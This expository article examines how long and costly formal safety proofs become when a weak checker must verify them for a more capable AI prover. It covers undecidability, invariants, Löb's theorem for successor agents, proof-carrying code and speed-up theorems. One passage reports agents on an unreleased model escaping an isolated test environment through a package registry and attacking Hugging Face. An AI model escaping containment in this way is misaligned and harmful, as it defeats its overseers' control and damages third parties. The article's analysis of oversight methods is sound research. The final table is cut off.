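# Length and cost of safety proofs that a weak checker must verify for a strong prover

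## Provers, checkers and the three costs of a proof

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system, or a single action it is about to take, cannot lead to an outcome that somebody has forbidden in advance. Engineers have written such proofs for a few compilers and operating-system kernels, and some AI researchers want to extend the practice to AI systems more capable than the people and programs supervising them. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that even an AI whose workings nobody understands should have to attach a safety proof to each action it recommends, and that cheap, reliable hardware should check the proof before a drone, a laboratory or a DNA synthesiser carries out the action. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because the hardware could detect a faulty proof without matching the AI's intelligence.

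All of this assumes that when a more capable system must prove each action safe to a simple checker, the proofs are short enough to write and easy enough to check. Tegmark and Omohundro are optimistic about this, largely because automated theorem proving has improved so fast. Results from the theory of proofs are more mixed, and understanding them requires a few definitions.

A *formal proof* is a finite text in which every step follows from axioms by fixed rules that a program can check. The axioms and rules make up a *theory*. Some theories are stronger than others. For example, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of mathematics, proves everything that the standard theory of arithmetic proves, and more. The *prover* is whatever produces the proof, such as a person, a search program or an AI. The *checker*, often called a verifier in the literature, is the simpler, trusted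 procedure that accepts or rejects the proof. The *specification* is the formal statement of what counts as safe. A checker can establish that a proof of the specification is correct, but not that the specification captures what people meant by "safe".

### Length, production and checking

*Proof length* is the number of symbols or steps in the proof. *Production cost* is the computation or labour needed to find and write it, and *checking cost* is the computation, memory and time the checker spends on it. A proof can be high on one of these measures and low on another, so a single measure of how hard the proof is can't replace all three.

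A proof's length sets a minimum on its production cost, since something has to write every symbol, but it sets no maximum. In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had troubled number theorists for decades, do not exist. The proof was eight pages long, and the mathematician Ben Green then shortened it to five. Generations of mathematicians had failed to find such a proof, yet an expert can read five pages in a few hours, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 observed in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

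Checking time can also be far longer than a proof's length suggests. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that a Turing machine (a minimal abstract computer) with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. The proof is about 38,000 lines long and written for Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. Checking it at first took about 13 hours on a standard laptop, because the proof includes a program that goes through 181,385,789 machines, and Coq has to run that program as well as check a proof that it is correct. A faster engine and 13 processor cores later cut the time to about 45 minutes. To know what the theorem states, a person has to read only a 121-line file.

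The length of one proof is a poor guide to the length of the shortest proof of the same statement. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved the same conjecture in algebraic complexity within hours of each other. Anthropic's proof ran to 73,000 lines in the proof language Lean and OpenAI's to 440,000, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that same month came to 17.4 million lines, according to Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking that it is correct would not show whether anyone could shorten it drastically.

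### Why tests do not add up to safety

The statement that a program is safe has an awkward logical form. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, write Viol(P, x, s) for "program P, run on input x for s steps, has produced a violation". Anyone can decide this for given values by running the program and looking. Safety is then the statement

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s),

that is, no input and no number of steps ever produces a violation. Logicians call a claim that every case passes a mechanical test a Π1 statement, or universal statement. One violation refutes it. No finite list of passed tests establishes it, because the next input may be the bad one.

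"This sentence has a proof" has the opposite form, Σ1, which is a claim that at least one case passes. A single example, here the proof, settles it permanently. Kang and Kim use the contrast between the two forms to explain two events of 2026. In July, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model got out of an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by another internal model. In both cases a statistical model proposed candidates (exploits or proofs) and a mechanical check kept whatever worked. The mathematicians were looking for an example and got one, while the defenders wanted there to be no working exploit and had only a record of tests the environment had passed.

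One might hope that a good enough AI closes the gap. If it has studied every exploit ever written and still finds nothing wrong with a program, surely the program is safe? Kang and Kim prove that no such rule can be reliable across all programs. The background is Alan Turing's theorem of 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Safety inherits the difficulty. Take a program Q known to be unsafe, and for any machine M build a new program that first simulates M and then, if M stops, runs Q. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so a procedure that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would also solve Turing's problem. (The argument needs the simulation itself to do no harm.)

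Suppose a computable proposer is paired with the checker and given a limited number of attempts for each program. Any violation the pair reports is real, but the pair will also report "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If there were only finitely many such errors, one could correct them with a lookup table and obtain the impossible procedure for sorting safe programs from unsafe ones. This holds for any computable proposer, whether it is a model trained on every proof ever written or a program that tries candidates in alphabetical order.

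This result is weaker than it may sound, because it gives no estimate of how many of the infinitely many failures are programs anyone cares about. A better proposer does find more violations and more proofs within the same budget, but when it finds neither, that doesn't guarantee the program is safe.

### What undecidability leaves open

Undecidability means that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program. It does not show that any particular program lacks a safety proof. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but people can build AIs from components and operations already proved to have the property they want.

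The Busy Beaver proof is good evidence for this reading. It establishes whether each of 181,385,789 Turing machines halts. Turing showed that no method can decide this for every machine, so Blanchard and colleagues wrote a series of partial methods and proved the last 13 machines non-halting one at a time.

A six-state machine called Antihydra runs forever if a certain sequence of whole numbers, starting from 8, never accumulates more than twice as many odd terms as even ones. A probabilistic analysis puts the chance that it ever stops at about 5 × 10^−224394395, but as of 2025 no one had proved that it runs forever. Researchers have also built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, and ZF cannot prove that it never stops. So some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory, and even very small programs can defeat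 every known proof method.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes that no verifier of highly general systems can be infallible, complete and tractable at once, and that a system that rewrites itself keeps presenting the verifier with new cases. He grants that one fixed, finite system can be verified at one moment. A checker that requires proofs can work within the limits of his theorem by giving up completeness, refusing every action that arrives without a proof, including the safe ones. How much usefulness this sacrifices depends on how many safe actions have proofs that the prover has the resources to produce.

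### A counter with 2^64 states

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could check every state they can reach. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and real machines have billions of bits. Even for n = 64, there are up to about 1.8 × 10^19 states, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

A proof does not have to visit the states one by one. Consider a program with a 64-bit counter that starts at zero. At each step somebody outside the program chooses an even number, and the program adds it to the counter, wrapping round at 2^64. The specification is that the counter never reaches the value whose 64 bits are all ones. The proof rests on the property "the counter is even" and on three checks:

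1. The property holds at the start, because zero is even.
2. Every step preserves it, because an even number plus an even number is even, and wrapping round subtracts 2^64, which is even too.
3. It rules out a violation, because a number whose last bit is one is odd.

The counter is safe on runs of any length, by induction on the number of steps. A property that passes these three checks is an *invariant*. For a 640-bit counter, enumeration is infeasible, but the same proof still works.

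The example is a simplified form of one in *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019), by Feldman, Immerman and colleagues. In their version, a second set of variables determines which of the n bits counts as the last, so the invariant needs n clauses. Their version also shows how much production cost can vary for the same proof. An algorithm that starts from the forbidden value and excludes the dangerous states one at a time needs a number of queries exponential in n. One that removes the irrelevant details from each dangerous state before excluding it finds the invariant in n² queries, or 4,096 for 64 bits.

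Someone still has to find an invariant such as evenness, and that can be hard. Feldman and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that learns about a program only through a broad class of yes-or-no queries, without reading its code, must sometimes make exponentially many of them, even with unlimited computing power between queries. This bound does not apply to a prover that reads the code. There may also be no short invariant to find. Every safe finite system has an invariant, because the set of states it can reach is one, but describing that set may take about as much space as listing it.

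### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, provides a way to ask how common such systems are. It counts a procedure as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast procedure can answer. *NP* is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast procedure can check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. *coNP* is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate.

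Deciding whether a loop-free program is safe on all its inputs is a coNP problem. One input that triggers a failure proves the program unsafe, but there is no equally obvious proof that a program is safe. If every safe program of this kind had a short, quickly checkable certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow turned this into a theorem about proofs in the 1970s. As *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) states it, NP differs from coNP exactly when every proof system for the logic of "and", "or" and "not" has true statements whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial.

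Programs with loops are worse, because they can run for exponentially many steps in a small memory. Questions about such programs often fall in PSPACE, the class of questions that a procedure can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Bournez (2026), in *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow*, constructs a family of systems with fixed equations of motion in which every safe member has a certificate, in effect an invariant in the form of a polynomial. A checker needs only polynomial time in the length of the system's description and the certificate. But no polynomial bounds the length of the certificates unless NP = PSPACE, because deciding safety in this family is as hard as any question in PSPACE, and certificates of polynomial length would put it in NP.

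A proof can be costly to produce even when it is short. Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956 that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, it could replace mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions. Atserias and Müller showed in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) that even for Resolution, a simple and much-studied proof system, no procedure can always find a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one, unless P = NP.

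These results carry conditions. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, though Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ. A similar expectation failed in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a related conjecture about how long the hardest NP problems take, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported. The results also concern worst cases. Bournez notes that his theorem does not exclude efficient certificates for structured applications. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system so that its safety has a proof, instead of building it first and looking for a proof later.

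### One action or the whole system

A proof about a whole system covers every input the system could receive. For a neural network that reads L bits, that means covering 2^L inputs, a problem Melo and colleagues call decidable but intractable. They prefer to run a judging function on each output and substitute a harmless default for any output it rejects. The function then has to check only one input and its output at a time. A scheme that requires a proof for each action also narrows the task to one case at a time.

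The guarantee is weaker when an agent calls a language model in a loop. A single call always ends, but the loop may not, and because the judge approves each output separately, several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. One remedy is to require that each action, taken from any state with a certain property, lead only to states with that property, whatever the surroundings do. This is the second check in the example of the counter, which the prover now proves one action at a time, and the same induction then covers the whole run.

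"Whatever the surroundings do" makes the claim universal again, though, and it needs a *world model*, a formal description of those surroundings. Kang and Kim list four assumptions behind any safety proof, which are that the checker accepts only genuine proofs, the theory is consistent, the specification means what people intended, and the model matches the deployed system. The last assumption failed in the July escape. The agents left through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access. The tests had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the real one could also be made to send requests from its own server. A safety proof for the tested model would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

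## A successor agent that must prove each action safe

An AI agent that can write software can also write its own replacement. A cautious designer would want a safety proof for that action more than for almost any other, but the proof is hard to supply. If the agent could work out in detail what a more capable successor would do, it would already be as capable as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this the Vingean principle in a paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). The agent therefore has to approve its successor on general grounds. *Vingean reflection*, an Alignment Forum article, says the agent should mention the successor's actions "only inside of quantifiers", that is, in statements about every action the successor might take.

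### An agent that acts only on proofs

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor built on the same plan. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, reduce the question to a small model. After each observation o the agent has a default action, which may be to do nothing. An untrusted component, the suggester, can propose another action a, together with a formal proof in some theory T that

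EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default).

EU stands for expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the default.

This design is cautious because the agent departs from the default only when T proves that the other action is at least as good. An outside observer who believes the theorems of T will therefore believe that the agent does at least as well as the default.

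The suggester may propose replacing the agent with a successor that has the same design but a more capable suggester. It then needs a proof in T that the successor will do at least as well as the default. The obvious attempt at a proof is as follows.

1. The successor's code shows that, whatever it observes, it takes either the default action or an action that comes with a valid proof.
2. If it takes the default, nothing is lost.
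3. If it takes another action, T proves that this action is at least as good as the default.
4. Therefore the action is at least as good as the default.

The first three steps go through in T. The fourth moves from "T proves that the action is good" to "the action is good". If the agent knew which action the successor would take, and had the proof, it could simply repeat the proof and would need no general principle. It doesn't know, so it needs the principle for all actions at once. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", it needs T to prove

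□φ → φ

whenever φ is a statement that some action is good. The informal argument for the original agent relied on the same principle, but there people outside T supplied it. Here T has to supply it about itself.

### What Löb's theorem forbids

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. It follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent, which means that T already proves φ.

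A theory can therefore prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ holds" only when it already proves φ. To complete step 4 for every action, T would have to prove that every action, even a disastrous one, is at least as good as the default. Fallenstein and Soares note that this would make the default the worst policy available.

Adding the principle as an axiom makes T inconsistent, and it can also justify terrible decisions. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some time. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. With the extra axiom, it can argue that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later still, so it doesn't need to press it now. The same argument works at every later moment, so the button is never pressed. An agent that uses ordinary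 set theory cannot complete the argument, so it takes its default action, which in this example is to press the button. The obstacle therefore prevents the agent from postponing forever, and any way around the obstacle must also prevent this.

This problem has partial solutions. One is to prepare a sequence of theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, each with an added axiom that the theorems of the one before are true. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, but after seven rewrites no weaker theory is left. Fallenstein found a better sequence, which never ends and in which each theory proves that the next one is right about universal statements, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world". Such statements cover a good deal of what a safety proof needs. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a principle of this general kind in HOL4, a working theorem prover, but had to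 assume a large-cardinal axiom, which goes beyond ordinary set theory.

Wholesale approval is therefore possible if one accepts extra axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem. They also thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They defend the model by arguing that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code, even if it is a poor one for describing the physical world.

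### A cap on proof length

A real agent looks only for proofs that fit in its memory. "T proves φ in at most k characters", which logicians write as □ₖφ, is a claim that a program can settle by looking through finitely many texts, so one might hope that Löb's theorem loses its grip. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that it mostly doesn't. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Critch's theorem, which also assumes that the proof system can handle its own proofs efficiently, says that if T proves

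∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)),

then there is some number k̂ for which T proves

∀k > k̂, p(k).

Number all possible actions, and let p(k) be the statement "action k is safe". If a theory proved, in one argument covering every k, that its capped proofs of safety are reliable, it would also prove that every action after number k̂ is safe.

The words "covering every k" matter because, for one fixed cap, T can always prove that its capped proofs of φ are reliable. The crude method is to check every text up to that length. Either one of them proves φ, in which case T proves φ, or none does and there is no capped proof whose reliability needs showing. With 50 symbols and a cap of 1,000 characters, there are about 10^1699 texts to check. Logicians know far shorter proofs of such statements, but their length still grows with the cap. A cap therefore makes the proof possible, but the agent needs a longer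 one whenever it wants to approve a successor that uses longer proofs.

Critch himself applies the theorem to FairBot, a program that reads another program's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within k characters, that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other for large enough k. If a proof of cooperation exists within the cap, both find it and cooperate, and this implication is the hypothesis of the theorem. Critch had put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first got it wrong, since it looks as if each program would search in vain for a proof that the other moves first.

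Nobody has worked out how large is large enough for a real proof system. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) lists the systematic tracking of these proof lengths as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) makes the theorem easier to apply by replacing one of Critch's four efficiency assumptions with a weaker bound that the paper proves. The bound is on the cost of checking a proof inside the system, and it can be polynomial rather than linear. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks how long a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem must be when the proof of its hypothesis has k symbols. According to the paper, a polynomial answer with explicit constants would turn the argument from a proof that some sufficient length exists into a bound on that length.

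### One proof per action

The agent does not need to approve the successor's reasoning in general if a checker sits between the successor and everything it can act on. For each action it proposes, the successor gives the checker a proof in T that the action is safe. The statement it proves is about that action and its effects, and does not contain the provability symbol □. This avoids the troublesome step of inferring that an action is safe from the mere existence of a proof, because the checker can read the proof itself.

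Building the successor is itself an action, so it needs its own proof. If that proof had to show that everything the successor ever does will be safe, Löb's theorem would again be an obstacle. The specification can instead require only a proof that building the successor does no harm in itself, and that afterwards the new program still has no route to the outside world except through the checker. T can prove this from the design of the machine, given a correct model of it. After n actions there are n proofs, which together prove in T that the run so far has been safe. T never proves in advance that every future action that passes the check will be safe. The people who installed the checker believe that every such action will be safe because they believe that T's theorems are true, and Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from believing it.

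The successor has to write every proof in the checker's theory T, even if it knows from stronger axioms that an action is safe and the proof in T is much longer or does not exist. Every action also has to wait for its proof, so the successor needs a default that is safe in the meantime. Fallenstein and Soares say that doing nothing is at least unlikely to destroy the world, but it is a bad default for a car at motorway speed.

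Actions that are each proved safe can still be unsafe together. Suppose an account holds $100 and must never go below zero, and two agents each submit a payment of $60 with a correct proof that 100 − 60 is not negative. If the checker accepts both, the account ends at −$20. To prevent this, the checker can require each proof to start from the state left by the previous action. The second agent then has to prove that 40 − 60 is not negative, and fails. Every accepted action now preserves the invariant "the balance is at least zero", but the agents can no longer prepare their proofs independently. They could if each had its own $50 to spend, though the checker would then reject a single payment of $60 that was safe.

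*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) separates the *policy*, which each change must meet, from the *guarantee*, a property that the system keeps through any number of changes. Amin demonstrates this with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and lets those programs modify the interpreter while it is running. Each modification needs a proof in Lean that it is a conservative extension, meaning roughly that whatever worked before still gives the same result. One accepted change allows a number to be used in place of a function, so that (2 3 4) now evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

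The guarantee from Amin's policy holds over a series of changes because a conservative extension of a conservative extension is itself a conservative extension of the original. Many criteria that seem sensible lack this property. For example, if each change may raise a result by one per cent, a hundred permitted changes can multiply it by about 2.7.

### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a working system of this kind, for programs instead of actions. Its goal was to let an operating-system kernel, which has full control of the machine, run an untrusted user's machine code at full speed. The method, proof-carrying code, has four steps.

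1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It states what memory a program may read and write, and a precondition, which lists what the kernel guarantees when it starts the program.
2. A fixed procedure works through the program's instructions and produces a formula whose truth guarantees that no instruction breaks the policy.
3. The user, who is the prover, finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the code.
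4. The kernel computes the formula afresh from the code it has received and checks that the attached proof proves it.

The kernel computes the formula itself, so if someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the change is caught or the code is still safe. The checker was about five pages of C.

Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, small programs that decide whether an incoming network packet should go to a particular application.

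| Filter | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) | Memory for checking (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no human help, so producing a proof took thousands of times as long as checking it. After the check, the filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters in the standard system, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. Filter 4 made up for its checking time after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the network they measured.

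These numbers are good, but they come from an easy case. None of the four filters contains a loop, and the policy covers only memory access and termination, which are far simpler to specify than harm in the world. A program with loops needs an invariant for each loop. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula handled one such program, a function that adds up the numbers in a list, but he thought the method was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that produce a proof while they translate a program.

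Necula also pointed out that the producer can change the code to make it easier to prove safe. If it is hard to show that a program never reads past the end of a table, the producer can insert a test before each read, which makes the proof simple. An agent can change its actions in the same way. It may be hard to prove that a purchasing plan stays within budget whatever suppliers charge, but easy once the plan includes an order to stop spending at a fixed sum.

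### When one check is enough

The kernel checked each filter once and then ran it on every packet. One check was enough because the formula begins "for all contents of the registers and of memory that satisfy the precondition", so a single proof covers every packet that meets the precondition. The proof remains valid as long as the code, the policy and the precondition don't change. For the filters, the precondition includes a packet length of at least 64 bytes, the minimum on an Ethernet network. If the kernel started passing on 40-byte packets, the old proofs would not apply to them, and the user would need a new proof, or possibly a new filter.

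A kernel can guarantee its precondition because it controls the relevant memory, but an agent in the physical world usually has to measure whether its precondition holds. For example, a proof that a delivery robot can cross a yard safely when nothing is moving within ten metres may remain usable for years, but someone or something has to check for each crossing that nothing is moving in that range. If a forklift is moving there, the robot needs a different proof.

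Tegmark and Omohundro allow for checks in advance or in real time. Which is practical depends largely on how general a theorem the prover can prove. A theorem with a broad precondition covers many situations but is harder to prove and may be false, while a theorem about one situation is easier to prove but may never be useful again.

The far end of this scale is a proof that the successor's whole program behaves safely in every situation. Löb's theorem does not block such a proof if it relies on what the code does and never on the inference that the successor must be right because it found a proof. The filters' proofs were of this kind. The obstacle is complexity. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect that powerful programs with such proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify easily.

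### A million actions a day

Suppose an agent takes N actions a day, an already checked proof covers a share r of them, and each new proof takes c seconds to check. Checking then occupies N(1 − r)c / 86,400 machines full time. For a million actions a day, this gives:

| Checking time per new proof | No reuse | 99% reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2.35 milliseconds (the slowest packet filter) | 39 minutes a day on one machine | 24 seconds a day on one machine |
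| 1 second (an assumed value) | 12 machines | 2.8 hours a day on one machine |
| 45 minutes (the Busy Beaver proof, on 13 cores) | 31,250 machines | 313 machines |

The first row is based on the speed of a 175-MHz workstation from 1996, so a current machine would be much faster. It also rests on the optimistic assumption that proofs about actions are as simple as proofs about packet filters. The last row is an extreme that few actions should approach. All the figures exclude the time needed to test whether an old proof's precondition holds and the time needed to produce proofs. Without reuse, producing proofs at 5 to 10 seconds each would occupy between 58 and 116 of the 1996 workstations, while checking them would take one workstation 39 minutes a day.

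The table also assumes that the machines can check proofs in parallel, which the example of the two payments puts in doubt. If each proof has to start from the state that the last action left, and nobody can predict that state, the checks have to happen one after another and extra machines don't help. The system could then check about 37 million actions a day at 2.35 milliseconds per check, but only 32 a day at 45 minutes per check.

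## A prover that uses stronger axioms than its checker

A checker that relies on fewer axioms has fewer that could be wrong, so a cautious designer would give it a weak theory. The prover may well reason in a stronger one. Call the checker's theory S and the prover's theory T, and suppose that T proves everything S proves and more. Like the successor agent, the prover has to rewrite its argument in S, and the new proof, if one exists, may be far longer.

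### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Gödel stated that no computable function limits how much longer a statement's shortest proof may be in a weaker theory than in a stronger one. He considered a sequence of theories that starts with Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of whole numbers. The next theory can also talk about sets of whole numbers, the one above it about sets of such sets, and so on. Buss (2021) presents the theorem in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. For any two neighbouring theories and any computable function f, some statement is provable in both, but its shortest proof in the lower theory has more than f(k) steps, where k is the number of steps in its shortest proof in the higher one. The function f can be k², 2^k or a tower of k exponents.

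Gödel never published a proof of his theorem. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved it for length measured in symbols. Their results did not settle Gödel's own version, which counts steps, because a single step can contain a formula of any size. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps in the usual language with addition and multiplication.

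A self-referential statement gives the simplest example of a long proof. Let G be the statement "G has no S-proof shorter than N symbols", for some very large N. If G had an S-proof that short, S could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute G and make S inconsistent. So if S is consistent, G is true and every S-proof of it has at least N symbols. S does prove G, since an S-proof can go through every shorter text and show that none of them proves G. But a theory T that proves S consistent can prove G by the same argument as this paragraph, in a few pages at most, however large N is, as long as N has a short name such as 10^(10^100).

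*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a Lean-checked version of this result. It measures a proof by its numerical code, which is roughly 2^n for a proof of n characters. The lower bound on this code is 16 for the input 2 and 2^256 for the input 3. For an input of a billion, the statement has a proof that is too long for any human to write down or read.

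Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem is more general, and Pudlák (1998) gives a short proof of it in *The Lengths of Proofs*. Let α be any statement that S does not prove, and let T be S with α as an extra axiom. Suppose some computable function f limited the length of S-proofs in terms of T-proofs. For any statement φ, T has a very short proof of "α or φ", because α is an axiom. If S also proves "α or φ", it must have a proof within a length that f determines, so checking every text up to that length would show whether S proves it. But S proves "α or φ" exactly when S together with "not α" proves φ. The search would therefore decide, for every φ, whether S with "not α" proves φ, and no procedure can do that for a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic.

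Almost any new axiom shortens some proofs enormously. Pudlák calls this disturbing for people who want to show that a particular theorem has no feasible proof. Even if someone showed that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in ZF, it might have one after adding the plausible axiom that ZF is consistent. A safety checker may likewise refuse a safe action only because its designer left out one harmless axiom.

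### Finite consistency statements

The general argument does not identify a particular statement with a long proof. Logicians use consistency statements to find one. The *finite consistency statement* Con_T(n) is the claim that no proof in T of length n or less derives a contradiction. The statement is short, because writing n in binary takes about log n symbols. If it is true, even a very weak theory can prove it by checking every text of length n or less, but that proof is exponentially long in n.

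By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove Con_T(n) for all n at once. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a T-proof of Con_T(n) for a particular n needs at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a positive constant that depends on T. Buss sketches a proof of this bound that closely follows Gödel's proof.

1. Let D be the statement "D has no T-proof of m symbols or fewer". Like G, it is true if T is consistent, and so has no such proof.
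2. If D were false, T would have a proof of D of at most m symbols. Checking that proof would give a proof of "not D" of at most m^c symbols, for some constant c, and the two together would make a contradiction of length about m^c.
3. T can therefore derive D from Con_T(n) when n is about m^c, and the derivation is short.
4. If Con_T(n) had a T-proof much shorter than m symbols, D would have one of fewer than m symbols, which step 1 excludes. So Con_T(n) needs about m symbols, which is n^(1/c).

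Friedman asked whether polynomially many symbols would be enough. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1986 that they are, for a broad class of theories that includes PA and ZF. The usual way to prove a theory consistent is to show that its axioms are true, that its rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. T can't define truth for all its own statements, but it can define truth for statements of limited complexity. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2017) explains that a proof of n symbols contains only such statements, so the usual argument works in T with a partial definition of truth just large enough for n. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), when T has finitely many axioms, a program can write these consistency proofs in polynomial time.

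For many theories T with finitely many axioms, the upper and lower bounds are close if the proof system has a rule for naming an object after proving that it exists. The shortest T-proof of Con_T(n) then has at least a constant times n/(log n)² symbols and at most a constant times n.

### Pudlák's conjecture

A T-proof of Con_T(n) is useless to somebody who doubts T, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The checker needs a proof in S. Pudlák conjectures that for every S there is a stronger T such that no polynomial bounds the length of S-proofs of Con_T(n). In a stronger version, any T that proves S consistent is strong enough. In a weaker version, no procedure can construct these S-proofs in polynomial time.

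The main reason to believe the conjecture is that nobody can see how S could avoid checking every candidate proof. If T is only slightly stronger than S, a proof in S might cleverly summarize all the possible proofs. If T is much stronger, Joosten (2006), in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers*, finds it hard to imagine a proof in S that does anything except list up to 2^n candidate proofs and show that none of them ends in a contradiction.

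This is still a conjecture, and *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) reports it as one. A proof would be a major result, because the conjecture implies that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. If NP equalled coNP, a single theory S could prove Con_T(n) in polynomial length for every consistent T whose axioms can be recognised quickly. Joosten proves unconditionally that no such S exists if T may be any theory whose axioms a program can list. But that includes theories whose axioms can't be recognised quickly, which a checker couldn't use because it has to recognise each axiom a proof cites.

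Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out only polynomial-length proofs. The proofs could still be exponentially long or only slightly longer than any polynomial. The conjecture also concerns consistency statements, so a particular safety claim could still have a short proof in S that doesn't use T.

### From consistency to safety

An S-proof of Con_T(n) would let the checker accept safety proofs written in T, within limits. Suppose the prover supplies a T-proof of k symbols that no run of some program produces a violation. Suppose also that the claim is false, and let b be the number of symbols in a complete record of one run that does produce a violation, including the program, its input and every intermediate state.

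1. Anyone can check the record mechanically. T therefore has a proof that this run produces a violation, and the length of that proof is at most q(b) for some polynomial q.
2. This proof and the prover's proof together make a contradiction in T of length about k + q(b).
3. If Con_T(n) is true for an n at least that large, T has no such contradiction, so there is no such run.

A proof of Con_T(n) in S therefore guarantees that no run with a record of up to b symbols produces a violation, but it doesn't cover longer runs. The whole argument can be carried out in S, because even quite weak theories prove the general fact behind step 1. Joosten uses the same reasoning with logical tautologies in place of safety claims, and Pudlák proves a related result for a wider class of universal statements.

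One proof of Con_T(n) works for every action whose safety proof has at most k symbols and whose runs have records of at most b symbols, because Con_T(n) does not mention the program, the action or the specification. The checker verifies this proof once and can then accept safety proofs in T within those limits.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose k is 10 million, b is a billion and q(b) is 100b. Then n is about 10^11.

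| Length of the S-proof of Con_T(n) | Symbols for n = 10^11 |
|---|---|
| n | 10^11, or about 100 gigabytes |
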